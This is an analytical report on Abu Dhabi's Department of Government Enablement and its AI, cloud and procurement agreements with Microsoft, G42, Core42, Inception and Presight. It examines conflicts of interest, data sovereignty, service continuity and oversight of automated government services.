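# Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement and its agreements with Microsoft, G42, Core42 and Presight

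## Who are the parties, and what is Abu Dhabi trying to build?

The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) runs shared technology, staffing policy and digital services for the government of Abu Dhabi, the largest of the seven emirates that make up the United Arab Emirates (UAE). It aims to build artificial intelligence (AI) into all government processes by 2027, a goal it calls an "AI-native government". It depends on Microsoft and G42, an Abu Dhabi group of AI and cloud companies, for much of the computing and software. Two G42 companies, Core42 and Inception, supply cloud computing and office automation. A third, Presight, sells AI to other Abu Dhabi agencies.

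The DGE's powers cover only the emirate of Abu Dhabi's own departments, authorities, councils and funds. The emirate's government is easy to confuse with the UAE's federal government because Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan is both ruler of Abu Dhabi and president of the UAE. He created the DGE as ruler. The federal government has a separate AI programme, under which it plans to hand half of its sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office.

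### The department and its powers

Sheikh Mohamed issued the founding law, No. 14 of 2023, on 19 September 2023. The law, published in *The Official Gazette* (Abu Dhabi Government, 2023), created the Department of Government Enablement (DGE) to replace four bodies: the Department of Government Support, the Human Resources Authority, the Abu Dhabi School of Government and the Abu Dhabi Digital Authority. The DGE took over their staff, assets and obligations, and the emirate's Statistics Centre became an affiliate under its supervision. In a later account of the merger, the Department of Government Enablement (2026) also included TAMM, the emirate's app for public and private services, and Mawaheb, a platform that matches Emiratis with jobs.

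The law gives the DGE more power than the word "enablement" suggests. The department sets standards for every government entity in staffing, procurement and "digital affairs", which include AI, cloud systems, cybersecurity and government data, and it checks whether the entities comply. It also operates the systems they share, reviews their digital projects, and approves requests to connect their systems to one another or to outsiders. An Abu Dhabi agency that wanted to link its records to an AI supplier's software would ordinarily need the DGE's consent. Public and private companies must give the department the documents it needs for its work. It can fine violators up to AED 10 million (about US$2.7 million), suspend their activity or close them. Anyone who objects to a sanction appeals to the DGE itself, and an appeal that goes unanswered for ninety days counts as refused.

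The DGE is under the Abu Dhabi Executive Council, the emirate's cabinet, whose chairman is the crown prince, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed. The council approves the DGE's general policies and procurement rules, and can exempt any government entity from those rules. The DGE also needs the council's approval before outsourcing any of its functions to a private company.

Ahmed Tamim Hisham Al Kuttab has chaired the Department of Government Enablement (DGE) since its founding, according to the department's *Our commitment*. Ibrahim Nassir, undersecretary since March 2025, leads its procurement work.

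### The Digital Strategy 2025–2027

The plan that gives the DGE its deadline is the Abu Dhabi Government Digital Strategy 2025–2027, which the government announced on 21 January 2025, a date recorded by the law firm Akin Gump in *Abu Dhabi Aims to be World's First Fully AI-Native Government* (2025). The strategy commits AED 13 billion, or US$3.54 billion, over three years. In the launch text, the Department of Government Enablement's *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government*, the targets are these:

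- sovereign cloud computing for all government operations;
- digitisation and automation of all government processes;
- more than 200 AI solutions across government services;
- a single system for enterprise resource planning, meaning one shared set of software for finance, purchasing and staff records.

The department also forecast that the strategy would add more than AED 24 billion to the emirate's economic output by 2027 and create over 5,000 jobs. It did not publish its method for calculating either figure with the launch. G42 appears in the same text as a partner for AI infrastructure. Two months later, the DGE signed its cloud agreement with Microsoft and Core42.

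The wording of the targets has changed, which affects how demanding they are. In March 2025 the Department of Government Enablement (2025) spoke of automating 100 percent of government processes. By January 2026 the Department of Government Enablement (2026) was promising "100 per cent end-to-end digitisation", which could include an online form that an official still reads and decides on. The unit for counting AI has also changed. The promise in the strategy was for "solutions", but in September 2025 the Department of Government Enablement (2025) reported over 100 "use cases" across more than 40 entities, and in July 2026 the department set a target of hundreds of use cases and more than 1,000 agents.

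The overall goal also has no stated threshold for success. The Department of Government Enablement's *About DGE* defines an AI-native government as "embedding intelligence, automation, and data-driven decision-making across the entire public sector". An outsider could not use that definition to decide in 2027 whether Abu Dhabi had met the goal. The department has nonetheless kept the 2027 target date, and repeated it in July 2026.

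### Terms the agreements depend on

*Cloud computing* means renting storage and processing power over a network, in data centres that somebody else usually runs. The customer doesn't have to buy or maintain machines but gives up direct control of them, which is awkward for a government that holds medical, police or tax records. In a *sovereign cloud*, the state tries to keep control over where its data is stored and who can access it through contracts, technical controls and local operation.

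*Data residency* is a narrower promise that the supplier will store the data, and sometimes process them, inside a given country. When the DGE announced in July 2026 that AI processing for its staff's Microsoft office software would stay within the UAE, it was describing residency. A system can meet a residency guarantee and still fall short of sovereignty, because location alone does not determine who can read the data or which country's courts can order a supplier to hand them over.

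Unlike a chatbot, an *AI agent* carries out tasks as well as answering questions about them. It works through several steps and uses other software, with limited human direction. The DGE's example is TAMM AutoGov, a feature of the TAMM app that the department says handles licence renewals and medical appointments without users having to ask.

An *export licence* is a government's permission for a company to send a controlled product to a foreign buyer. It matters in Abu Dhabi because the most advanced AI chips are American designs, and the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security controls their export. An Abu Dhabi cloud company may have a signed customer and a finished data centre but still be waiting for US approval to receive the chips.

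### G42 and its companies

G42's parent company, Group 42 Holding Ltd, is a private company registered in Abu Dhabi Global Market, the emirate's financial free zone. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and a brother of the UAE's president. Fortune (2024) also described him as the country's national security adviser. Peng Xiao runs the group day to day and was still its chief executive in late October 2026, according to *UAE has opportunity to reinvent itself as exporter of intelligence* (Abigael, 2026).

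G42's ownership is harder to establish than its leadership. Microsoft holds a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sits on the board. Ithildin, an anonymous online dossier, traces ownership from Sheikh Tahnoon through a holding company called Royal Group. That would fit his role as chairman, but an anonymous dossier isn't enough to confirm it.

More information is public about Presight, because its shares have traded on the Abu Dhabi Securities Exchange since March 2023. According to its annual report for 2025, G42 held 68.4% of the company and another company, International Tech Group, held 15%, which leaves under 17% for all other shareholders. Revenue that year was AED 3.03 billion, with 38.5% from abroad. Core42 and Inception are not listed, so they don't have to disclose comparable information to stock-market investors.

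| Party | Owner | Role |
|---|---|---|
| DGE | Government of Abu Dhabi | Customer; also sets digital and procurement standards for the emirate's government |
| Microsoft | Public shareholders (US-listed) | Supplies the Azure cloud platform and office software; minority shareholder in G42 |
| G42 | Private; Microsoft holds a minority stake | Parent group for AI and cloud companies |
| Core42 | G42 | Sells sovereign cloud, AI infrastructure and digital services |
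| Inception | G42 | Sells AI products, including the (In)Government suite for government offices |
| Presight | G42 (68.4%), International Tech Group (15%), others | Sells data analysis and applied AI, for example for policing, emergencies and city management |

### Where customer and supplier overlap

Some of the same people appear on both the government and company sides of this market. The clearest case is the Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. The council has proposed AI policy for the emirate since January 2024 and, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council* page, guides its strategies for AI research and investment. When Sheikh Mohamed reconstituted the council in October 2025, the office listed eleven members, including the chairman. Four of them were also among the people the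 office named at G42's year-end board meeting for 2025: Sheikh Tahnoon, Peng Xiao, Khaldoon Al Mubarak and Jassem Al Zaabi. A fifth council member, Sultan Al Jaber, was then chairman of Presight.

Al Kuttab, who heads the DGE, joined the council only with the October 2025 resolution. An earlier membership list from the Abu Dhabi Media Office included Peng Xiao of G42 but not the head of the DGE, so G42 had a seat before the DGE did. At a meeting in October 2025, the council reviewed the Digital Strategy and heard a briefing on DGE projects (Abu Dhabi Media Office, 2025). G42's chairman therefore presided over a review of a programme in which G42 is a named partner.

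The overlap extends to the emirate's cabinet, the Abu Dhabi Executive Council. Presight's annual report for 2025 described its vice chairman, Mansoor Al Mansoori, as a member of the council, chairman of the emirate's Department of Health and chief executive of G42 International. He had earlier been chief operating officer of G42. In one respect his roles overlap more directly than Sheikh Tahnoon's, because he held an executive post in the supplier's group while sitting on the council that approves the DGE's procurement rules and any outsourcing of its functions.

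Some of these posts have changed. Presight (2024) announced Al Jaber, the UAE's industry minister and head of the state oil company ADNOC, as its chairman in June 2024. Shareholders elected a new board on 20 April 2026, and the directors chose a chairman and vice chairman the same day, according to the filings index FinancialReports' *Presight AI Holding PLC*. The board list in Presight's *Our Commitment* does not include Al Jaber. It lists Al Mansoori first, without a title, so he may have become chairman, but the list does not confirm it. Sheikh Tahnoon was still deputy ruler and chairman of the investment company MGX in May 2026, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's second board meeting of 2026* (2026). The official notices for his two most relevant posts are older, from October 2025 for the AI council and the end of 2025 for G42.

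None of this is evidence that anyone steered a contract. Abu Dhabi treats G42 as an instrument of national policy, and there is a practical reason to include the people who build the infrastructure in planning its use. But a government's usual leverage over a supplier is the threat to hire another, and that threat is weaker when the supplier's chairman is deputy ruler of the emirate and outranks the official who would have to make it.

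### What rules are public

Strong procurement rules could offset some of this. Under the 2023 law, the DGE drafts the regulations on government purchasing, the Executive Council approves them, and the DGE supervises their application, presumably including to its own contracts. None of the law's 25 articles deals with conflicts of interest. The DGE's *Laws, resolutions, and circulars* page, where a supplier or citizen would look first, lists a code of conduct for government employees and the emirate's human resources law, but no procurement regulation and no separate rule on conflicts of interest. Such rules may exist elsewhere.

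Vendors can register for tenders on the Abu Dhabi Procurement Gate website, and government employees can report misconduct confidentially through a channel called Tahadath. An outsider cannot learn from either whether an official with a post at G42 must step aside when the government buys from a G42 company.

On the supplier's side, Presight has to disclose its dealings with related parties, broadly the companies and people tied to it through ownership or control. Its *Reports and consolidated financial statements* for 2025 show that related parties owed Presight AED 202 million at year-end, up from AED 33 million a year earlier, and that Presight owed them AED 335 million. Hamda Almheiri, whom the company classed as independent, chaired the audit and risk committee that oversees Presight's financial reporting in 2025. At the time, she was also the executive in charge of government relations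 at ADQ, an Abu Dhabi state holding company.

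## What did the government get from Microsoft and Core42, and how sovereign is it?

The Abu Dhabi government got Microsoft's Azure cloud, hosted in data centres inside the UAE, with Core42 software on top that checks whether agencies follow national security rules. It has also given tens of thousands of its staff Microsoft's AI assistant. These arrangements give the government a good deal of control over where its data is stored, but much less over the platform, which belongs to Microsoft and depends on it to keep running.

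### The agreement of March 2025

The Department of Government Enablement announced the agreement on 18 March 2025. Its chairman, Al Kuttab, made the agreement with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Peng Xiao of G42. Sheikh Tahnoon attended. The department described him as deputy ruler and chairman of the AI council, but did not mention that he also chairs G42.

The three parties agreed to build a single cloud environment for the whole government, "capable of processing more than 11 million daily digital interactions" among agencies, residents and businesses. The next day, w.media's *Abu Dhabi gov't partners with Microsoft and Core42 to implement sovereign cloud* (2025) put the capacity at half a million. The DGE repeated the higher figure in July 2026, so this report uses it.

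Neither announcement defined an "interaction", but it can't mean a completed service. *Consider it done*, Welsch's feature for Microsoft, reported that users of the TAMM app made just over 10 million transactions in a year, or about 27,000 a day. The 11 million interactions must include much smaller events, perhaps every exchange of data between two government systems.

The figure described planned capacity in 2025, but by December 2026 Core42 was using it for actual traffic. Jaafar Al Hashimi, its acting vice president for government relations, said the cloud was handling more than 11 million interactions a day for over 47 government entities, according to Al Bayan's *«كور 42» تؤكد أن السيادة الرقمية تبدأ من تصنيف البيانات* (2026). It would be quite a coincidence for traffic to match the planned capacity. Core42's technology chief, Adrian Hobbs, had also already cited 47 entities in an earlier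 Gulf News article, *With AI and data explosion, creating 'sovereign cloud' is the key*. Core42 may be repeating old figures as current ones.

The announcement called the agreement "multi-year" but gave no price, length or exit terms. The price can't be inferred from the strategy's AED 13 billion budget, which covers far more than this contract. The exit terms matter most for sovereignty, because they normally set how long a supplier must keep serving a departing customer and in what form it must return the data.

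### How the layers fit together

Microsoft's data centres and Azure form the bottom layer, with Azure providing storage, processing power and ready-made software services. Microsoft launched its UAE cloud region in 2019 with three availability zones across Dubai, according to DatacenterDynamics. An availability zone is a site, or group of sites, with its own power and cooling, so that one can fail without stopping the others. In 2023 Microsoft and G42 also planned a sovereign cloud in data centres belonging to Khazna, a joint venture between G42 and the telecoms group e&. A promise to keep data in the UAE would therefore still allow it to be stored in Dubai, outside the emirate of Abu Dhabi.

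Core42's Insight software is the middle layer. It compares an agency's cloud settings with a library of technical rules drawn from UAE policy, scores the result and recommends fixes. Core42's product page lists more than 200 of these rules, while Al Hashimi spoke of over 1,000 across 22 compliance frameworks. Insight should catch mistakes such as an agency accidentally placing a database in a foreign data centre. But Al Hashimi described it as a form of self-assessment. It monitors the agency's own settings and does not let the agency overrule Microsoft.

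Encryption could do more to limit Microsoft's access. Core42 offers customers an external hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that holds encryption keys, and lets them manage the keys themselves. Anyone who obtained the stored files without the keys couldn't read them. Core42 doesn't say on its product page whether the DGE uses this option.

In February 2025, a month before the sovereign cloud agreement, the Department of Government Enablement (2025) named three Microsoft products for TAMM, a government application: Dynamics 365 for running its operations, Power BI for analysing data, and Azure as the underlying platform. So TAMM already used Azure, and the March announcement did not say whether it would move to Core42's version of Azure.

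### One request through TAMM

The fullest public account of TAMM's assistant is *TAMM AI Assistant*, published by LangChain, the American company whose software toolkit the assistant uses. It describes five workflows: looking up information about services, answering questions about the user's records, carrying out a service, general conversation, and transferring people to support. The table uses the example of a resident who wants to renew a driving licence.

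| Step | Documented or inferred? |
|---|---|
| The resident asks which documents are about to expire | Documented, as one of LangChain's sample questions |
| The assistant recognises a question about personal records and picks the matching workflow | Inferred from the separate workflows |
| It retrieves the resident's documents and history | Documented |
| A language model writes the reply | Partly documented: TAMM has had access to OpenAI's GPT-4 and the Arabic model Jais, but the choice between them for a given question is not public |
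| The resident asks for a renewal, and the assistant starts the same service that the app and website use | Documented for commonly requested services |
| The responsible agency's system checks the application and issues the licence | Inferred from TAMM's role as a front end for other agencies |
| Every step takes place inside the UAE | Inferred from the DGE's general commitment to sovereign cloud |

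The last row matters most for sovereignty. Welsch reported that TAMM ran on the Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, and on Compass 2.0, a G42 platform that gives customers access to many models. Neither Welsch nor LangChain said where the models processed residents' questions. The DGE's explicit promise of AI processing within the UAE, from July 2026, was about Microsoft's office assistant. Both accounts describe TAMM 3.0, which the DGE launched in October 2024 and has since replaced.

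The next version introduced AutoGov, which can act without the resident asking first. In *Abu Dhabi unveils world's first AI-powered public servant at GITEX Global 2025*, Lacsina reported from the launch that users choose which recurring tasks to hand over and how much automation to allow, and the system then carries out those tasks, including bill payments, without users logging in. Apolitical's *TAMM*, a case study for public servants, points out that this makes accuracy, consent and oversight more important. Users have a chance to notice a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but AutoGov may already have made a payment by the time they notice a mistake.

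The DGE is launching another version of TAMM at the December 2026 GITEX technology exhibition in Dubai, with an AI system called GovIQ, according to Al-Ittihad's *إطلاق النسخة الأحدث من منصة «تم» المدعومة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

### Which data may run on Azure

Core42 sells two clouds, and the sensitivity of the data decides which one an agency should use. Sovereign Public Cloud is the one built on Azure. Signature Private Cloud runs on equipment in G42's own data centres. Al Hashimi set out the rules in December 2026:

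- data that is open or for limited circulation goes to the Azure-based cloud;
- data for restricted circulation can go to either, depending on the risk;
- secret and top-secret data goes only to Signature.

Each agency classifies its own data, so the protection depends on thousands of judgements by officials who may also want the newest AI tools. Core42's product page describes a simpler version of the scheme, in which the Azure-based cloud hosts all data classed as "open" or "confidential/sensitive". Under either version, a large amount of personal information that residents consider private could be stored on Azure. Al Hashimi argued that only a limited group of systems needs the highest degree of sovereignty.

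The newest AI is easier to get in the less protected cloud. Core42 promises users of the Azure-based cloud the full range of Azure services, including generative AI. It was still planning an AI cloud for secret and top-secret government work in September 2026, when it agreed with the UAE Cyber Security Council to develop one, according to The Datatech Times' *Core42 and UAE Cyber Security Council sign sovereign AI cloud MoU* (2026).

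Core42 previewed Compass One in December 2026 and presents it as a way to manage this divide. The current Compass platform lets users choose where to run their AI, while Compass One would choose for them, according to Al Bayan's *«كور 42» تكشف عن منصة «Compass One» خلال «جيتكس جلوبال»* (2026). An agency would write rules about which models it allows and where they may process its data. Compass One would check each request against the rules, pick a model, a cloud and a type of chip, and record the decision. It could also refuse a request that broke the rules. For example, it might send a question about camping sites to a leading American model on Azure, and one containing a medical file to a UAE model on Signature.

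That would be a real addition, because Compass One would act on each request before any data moved, while Insight, as Core42 describes it, reviews how a cloud is set up. Compass One is still a preview, and Williams (2026), in *Core42 previews Compass One, a sovereign AI runtime*, noted that Core42 had not given details of pricing or pilot arrangements and that its technical claims needed independent testing. Core42 also built the product with Microsoft engineers, so adopting it would not be a move away from Microsoft.

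### What the government has deployed

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant inside Word, Outlook and other office programs. The Department of Government Enablement said the government had 35,000 Copilot licences by July 2026, made up of 9,000 existing licences and 26,000 new ones for civil servants in 27 entities. The department's promise to keep AI processing in the country depends on a Microsoft option called Advanced Data Residency, which comes with the licences. The department did not report how many licence holders use Copilot or how much time it saves them.

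The government also uses two Microsoft products, Sentinel and Defender XDR, to run a central security operations centre, where staff watch for cyberattacks. The centre covers about 60,000 users and tens of thousands of workloads. If the user count and the Copilot count refer to the same workforce, a little over half of it has Copilot.

TAMM has been running since 2018 and offered more than 1,150 public and private services by 2026. In January 2026 the DGE reported 3.8 million users, 92.5% satisfaction and 95% of requests resolved through AI, figures that Apolitical repeats as the government's own. Welsch gives the same number for the emirate's whole population, so the user count presumably includes visitors, businesses or people who rarely open the app. AutoGov is live, but neither Lacsina nor Apolitical says how many residents have switched it on.

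The 1,000 AI agents are still a target. In July 2026 the DGE was setting up the "AI Factory" that is supposed to produce them, and it did not say how many agents were already in use.

There is little outside evaluation. TAMM won a UN-backed e-government prize in 2025, but the winner was chosen by a global vote, so the prize is a poor substitute for an audit. Rashid's Fortune article, *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (2026), named earning trust and protecting privacy as the programme's challenge. The most revealing case may be in Welsch's feature for Microsoft, which is otherwise full of praise. A British resident who was stopped at immigration over an unfinished visa couldn't immediately find an answer in the app, so she phoned the helpline and a human agent resolved the problem.

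### Could a US court reach the data?

Microsoft is an American company, so under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities with the right warrant or order can require it to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad.

Core42 offers encryption with keys that the customer manages. This can protect stored data well if only the customer holds the keys. It is weaker protection for data that AI uses, because the system has to decrypt a letter before Copilot can summarise it. Core42 also lists Azure's confidential computing, which decrypts data only inside a protected part of the processor designed to keep even the cloud operator out. That could better protect data in AI applications that use it, but Core42 does not identify which government applications do.

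Core42 also says that its controls on Azure enable "UAE jurisdiction". They may well help an agency obey UAE law, but they cannot release Microsoft from American law. In *Signature Private Cloud*, Core42 promises that its other cloud has no foreign jurisdictions in the chain of custody, no remote administration and no support from abroad. It makes no equivalent promise for the cloud that runs on Azure. That cloud's name has also softened, to "Sovereign Enabled Public Cloud" in Telecompaper's *Core42 launches partner programme* (October 2026).

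Microsoft makes a similar distinction in its technical documentation, where it says that private clouds and Azure Local, which runs Azure on the customer's own premises, provide the strongest sovereignty controls. Its dedicated Sovereign Cloud programme is for European customers using European data centres, but Microsoft offers the technical controls worldwide.

### What if Microsoft stopped the service?

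A supplier might suspend service over a contract dispute, or because its own government ordered it to. Encryption does not protect against this, because a customer with full control of its keys still needs working machines.

Hobbs recognises the problem. He divides sovereignty into data, operations and technology, and says the third means keeping systems going through "geopolitical or commercial disruptions". He then claims that Core42's controls bring "the same level of assurance" to the public cloud as to the private one. That is hard to accept for such disruptions, because Insight can't keep Azure running without Microsoft, even if it reports that all of an agency's Azure settings are correct.

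Signature is Core42's more sovereign option. Local staff operate it, and Core42 built it on open-source software, which a customer can keep using if a supplier leaves. Core42 overstates the platform's independence when it says there is no foreign-controlled software in the critical path, because the platform uses OpenStack from Red Hat, an American company. It also runs on hardware from Nvidia, AMD and Dell. Those machines would keep working after a break with the United States, but replacements and supported updates would be harder to get.

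Moving there would also be a large job. An agency can move an ordinary database to another cloud with some effort, but Copilot, Dynamics 365 and Sentinel are Microsoft products that the government would have to replace. The security centre is the most awkward case because in a general suspension the government could lose its main way of detecting cyberattacks just as its other systems were failing.

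Microsoft plans to spend more than $7.9 billion in the UAE from 2026 to the end of 2029, including over $5.5 billion in capital spending on AI and cloud infrastructure (Microsoft, 2025). That strong commercial interest makes a voluntary withdrawal unlikely, but it wouldn't protect Abu Dhabi from a US government order.

### What if someone attacked the data centres?

The war with Iran, which began in February 2026, made this risk real. On 1 March Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. Banking, payments and other services failed. An Iranian news agency then published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Microsoft's offices and infrastructure.

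During the Amazon outage, Constellation Research's *For Middle East AI infrastructure, war is a risk factor* reported that Microsoft's Azure regions in the Middle East had so far been unaffected. On 2 April, Microsoft forum moderator Yadav (2026) told a customer moving from Amazon that both of Azure's UAE regions were running normally, in *Inquiry the status of Azure cloud services*.

Amazon's experience is still a warning for Azure's Dubai region and Core42's Signature cloud, which have three availability zones each, as Amazon's UAE region did. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reported that the strikes knocked out two of Amazon's zones. Three zones protect well against a fire or power cut at one site, but less well against an enemy that can hit several sites on the same morning. After the April ceasefire, Amazon was still describing the region as "unable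 to reliably support customer applications", according to Mobile Europe's *Amazon says UAE, Bahrain data centres will take months to repair*.

Amazon told its customers to move their work to regions outside the conflict area. That advice is difficult to follow for a government that has promised to keep its data at home. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* describes the same dilemma for companies, which can keep backups abroad and risk fines, or keep them at home and risk losing them along with the originals. RUSI cites Ukraine, which expanded its digital public services under Russian attack, as evidence that the ability to move data abroad can make a state more resilient. In this respect, strict data residency works against sovereignty, because a state loses control of its records if the only copies are destroyed.

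Yadav advised the customer leaving Amazon to copy systems from one UAE region to the other. This would help if an attack hit only one region, but both are within reach of the same missiles. In July 2026, Core42 was developing a Signature National Disaster Recovery Cloud to keep government agencies running through national-scale disruptions, according to Compare the Cloud's *Core42 and e& launch UAE's first sovereign GPU compute platform*.

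Core42's parent company, G42, has proposed something closer to Ukraine's approach. Under the "Digital Embassies" framework that G42 (2026) launched in January, before the war, a state would keep legal authority over its data wherever the infrastructure was. G42 pitched the idea to governments without their own data centres, but it could equally serve a government whose data centres are under attack. Abu Dhabi would first have to find a host country it trusted and accept that some of its data would be stored abroad.

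## What do Inception and Presight do for Abu Dhabi's government?

Inception is building AI tools for the government's purchasing and staffing offices. Presight sells data analysis and AI software to individual agencies, including the police, and since 2025 it has also had a contract with the DGE. The two companies' software can influence official decisions more directly than Core42's cloud can, including which company gets a government order, who is put forward for a job and whom the police investigate.

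### Inception's agreement with the DGE

The Department of Government Enablement (2026) announced its agreement with Inception on 10 February 2026. The two will develop and deploy (In)Government, a suite of AI products for back-office work, starting with procurement and "human capital", which here means recruitment and careers. The department expects about 25 AI use cases from procurement and at least 10 from human capital. These would be roughly a sixth of the more than 200 use cases it was then planning for the whole government. The announcement did not include a price or the names of any AI models.

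The DGE also said that more than 100 use cases were already running, the same figure it had given five months earlier, in September. Because "more than 100" is a minimum, the actual number may have grown in that time.

Wesam Lootah, a director general at the DGE, said the agreement centred on "domain rewiring". This means asking how a whole area of government work would look if it were designed today around AI, including how departments organise themselves and what skills their staff need. A rewired purchasing office might stop issuing tender documents for routine goods. The tools the DGE has listed are more conventional. They speed up steps that a large purchasing office already follows, namely registration, tendering, negotiation and ordering.

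### One purchase, step by step

(In)Procurement covers procurement from registering suppliers to analysing contracts. The table uses the example of an agency that wants to hire a cleaning company and later needs to reorder supplies from it. The middle column gives the DGE's description, and the last column is an inference from it.

| Step | What the software does | Does it prepare the decision or take it? |
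|---|---|---|
| The company registers as a supplier | Automates registration from end to end | Probably takes it, at least in simple cases |
| The agency writes a request for proposals | Helps to create the document | Prepares it |
| The agency compares bids and picks a winner | Not described | Unknown |
| The two sides negotiate | A "copilot" assists the negotiator | Prepares it |
| The agency signs the contract | Not described | Unknown |
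| The agency reorders supplies | A "virtual purchasing assistant" handles the repeat order | Probably takes it, perhaps up to a spending limit |
| Managers review the spending | Analyses contracts, demand and performance | Prepares it |

The DGE did not mention human review at any of these steps. A person presumably still signs large contracts, and the word "copilot" implies a human negotiator. Review matters more at registration, where a mistaken rejection could keep a company out of every later tender. The 2023 law lets companies appeal to the DGE against sanctions it imposes, but a rejected registration may not count as a sanction.

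Some evidence suggests that automation in government offices already goes beyond drafting. Rasheed (2026), in *Abu Dhabi to showcase more than 80 AI projects at GITEX 2026*, reported that AI was automating internal "approvals, reviews and routine administrative tasks". The government argues that this frees employees for work that needs their expertise. But reviewers often catch mistakes, so automating reviews removes a safeguard unless a person still checks a sample of the results.

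The DGE plans to launch an AI procurement platform at the GITEX exhibition, which opens on 7 December 2026. The department described the platform as a way to cut the time employees spend on routine preparatory tasks, which suggests that officials would still make the final decisions. Rasheed did not name the supplier, but the timing would fit (In)Procurement.

The agreement also creates a conflict of interest. Inception's sister companies sell to the same government, so an agency could use one G42 company's software to negotiate with another. The software could also let its operator see what agencies plan to buy and what G42's competitors charge. The contract may separate Inception's procurement tools from the rest of the group, but the DGE did not mention any such separation when it announced the deal.

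### Matching people to jobs

Inception's Talent Enablement Platform supports the Mawaheb job-matching service. The system uses data on who got hired and who stayed to adjust its later matches. This could make it better than a system that only compares CVs with job descriptions, since a candidate who looks suitable on paper may still resign within months.

A system that learns from past hiring can also repeat past bias. If employers have tended to pass over women for engineering jobs, the system could learn that women are poor matches for engineering and stop suggesting them. Employers would then see and hire fewer women, producing more data that appear to support the pattern. To catch this, the DGE would need to compare the system's suggestions across groups of equally qualified people. It did not mention such a test in February, or say whether applicants could find out why the system ranked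 them as it did.

The software company UnifyApps is also automating government offices. In October 2025 the Department of Government Enablement (2025) launched "AI-in-a-box" with UnifyApps to let 50,000 employees build AI applications without writing code. The DGE planned to reach every government entity by mid-2026. This gives it an alternative to Inception for small tasks, but also means many more people will be creating software that somebody has to check.

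### Presight's contract with the DGE

Presight (2025) told investors in November that it had signed a contract with the DGE for data and AI services, including system integration (making separate systems work together). Its chief executive, Thomas Pramotedham, called the contract a master service agreement covering multiple projects. Such an agreement usually sets general terms, and the customer then orders each project separately, so the signature alone doesn't show how much work the DGE has bought.

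In its written results the same day, Presight (2025) confirmed "new agreements" with the DGE but described the work as covering "federal entities". The DGE has no authority over federal bodies, so this was probably a mistake. Presight did not give the contract's value. Its new orders from all customers that quarter totalled AED 685 million, so the DGE's orders in that quarter could not have exceeded that amount.

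Presight did not list the projects either, but its products give some idea of what they might involve. In an interview for *Presight taps into Abu Dhabi's AI ecosystem* (Alzaabi, 2025), Presight's chief operating officer, Adel Alsharji, described tools for sharing data securely, writing reports automatically and processing large volumes of data. The article counted Presight among the contributors to the Digital Strategy's 200-plus AI solutions.

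The DGE did not name Presight as a partner in its announcements for the first three days of GITEX in October 2025, but it did not name every partner in them. On the second day, the Department of Government Enablement (2025) counted five partnerships for digital infrastructure but named only four companies: CyberGate, Core42, Microsoft and Etisalat by e&. The government made 55 partnerships during the week, according to the Department of Government Enablement (2025). Presight's absence is therefore weak evidence against a contract that the company reported to its shareholders.

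### Cooperation agreements and paid work

Many of Presight's announcements concern cooperation agreements, in which two parties say what they intend to do together. Such an agreement may lead to a contract, under which the customer owes money, or to nothing.

| Abu Dhabi body | What the parties announced | Evidence of paid work |
|---|---|---|
| DGE | Master service agreement, 2025 | Presight reported a contract |
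| Police | Cooperation agreement, July 2025 | Presight reported a first contract later that quarter |
| Department of Economic Development | Extension of work on a procurement platform for small firms, 2025 | Presight reported an existing client of about 18 months |
| Department of Energy | Cooperation agreement, 2025 | No price or contract in the announcement |
| Civil Defence Authority | Cooperation agreement, May 2026 | No price or contract in the announcement |
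| Chamber of Commerce and Industry | Cooperation agreement, May 2026 | A pilot; member firms get "preferential rates" |

Under the agreement with the Department of Energy, Presight and its subsidiary AIQ will help to build AD.WE, a single control centre for electricity and water, and a hub for all the data of the department and the sector's companies (Abu Dhabi Media Office, 2025). The department's chairman said that the sector's data go back to 1958. The agreement does not appear to be exclusive, since the department announced a project with Google Cloud that October to manage renewable energy on the power grid.

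Presight's account to investors made its work with Civil Defence sound more advanced than the later agreement does. In November 2025, Pramotedham listed the authority among the "high impact agreements" from GITEX and said that Presight's national emergency platform was "extending" to it. Six months later, Presight (2026) announced a cooperation agreement under which the two sides "will explore" predictive dispatching, early fire detection and risk mapping. That wording suggests the work had barely started.

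The Chamber's programme offers AI agents to small and medium-sized companies. Presight (2026) put the potential market at more than 102,000 registered firms, but the programme began with a pilot group of unstated size. The promise of preferential rates implies that firms will pay at least part of the cost, so the programme is closer to a sales channel than a government purchase.

### How much of Presight's revenue comes from government?

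Presight's *Review report and condensed consolidated interim financial information* (2026) puts revenue for the first half of 2026 at AED 1,402 million. Related parties accounted for AED 658 million of this, or 47%, down from 87% a year earlier. These half-year figures are unaudited. Related parties include both the Government of Abu Dhabi and companies under the same control as Presight, and the note on them does not separate the two, so it does not show how much revenue came from the government.

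Presight's related-party revenue is also a poor measure of its sales to government within the UAE. In the first half of 2025, related parties accounted for AED 945 million of revenue, while all of Presight's UAE sales came to only AED 820 million, so at least AED 125 million of related-party revenue must have come from outside the country.

Presight's UAE revenue rose by a quarter over the same period, so the steep fall in the related-party share doesn't mean that it is losing domestic work. Middle East AI News' *Presight Q2 revenue jumps 36% to AED 713 million* (2026) reported record domestic orders of AED 2.5 billion in the second quarter and the renewal of every major national programme. Growth continued into the autumn, according to the nine-month figures in TradeArabia's *Presight 9M profit after tax 23.5%, revenue up 23.6% to $590m* (2026).

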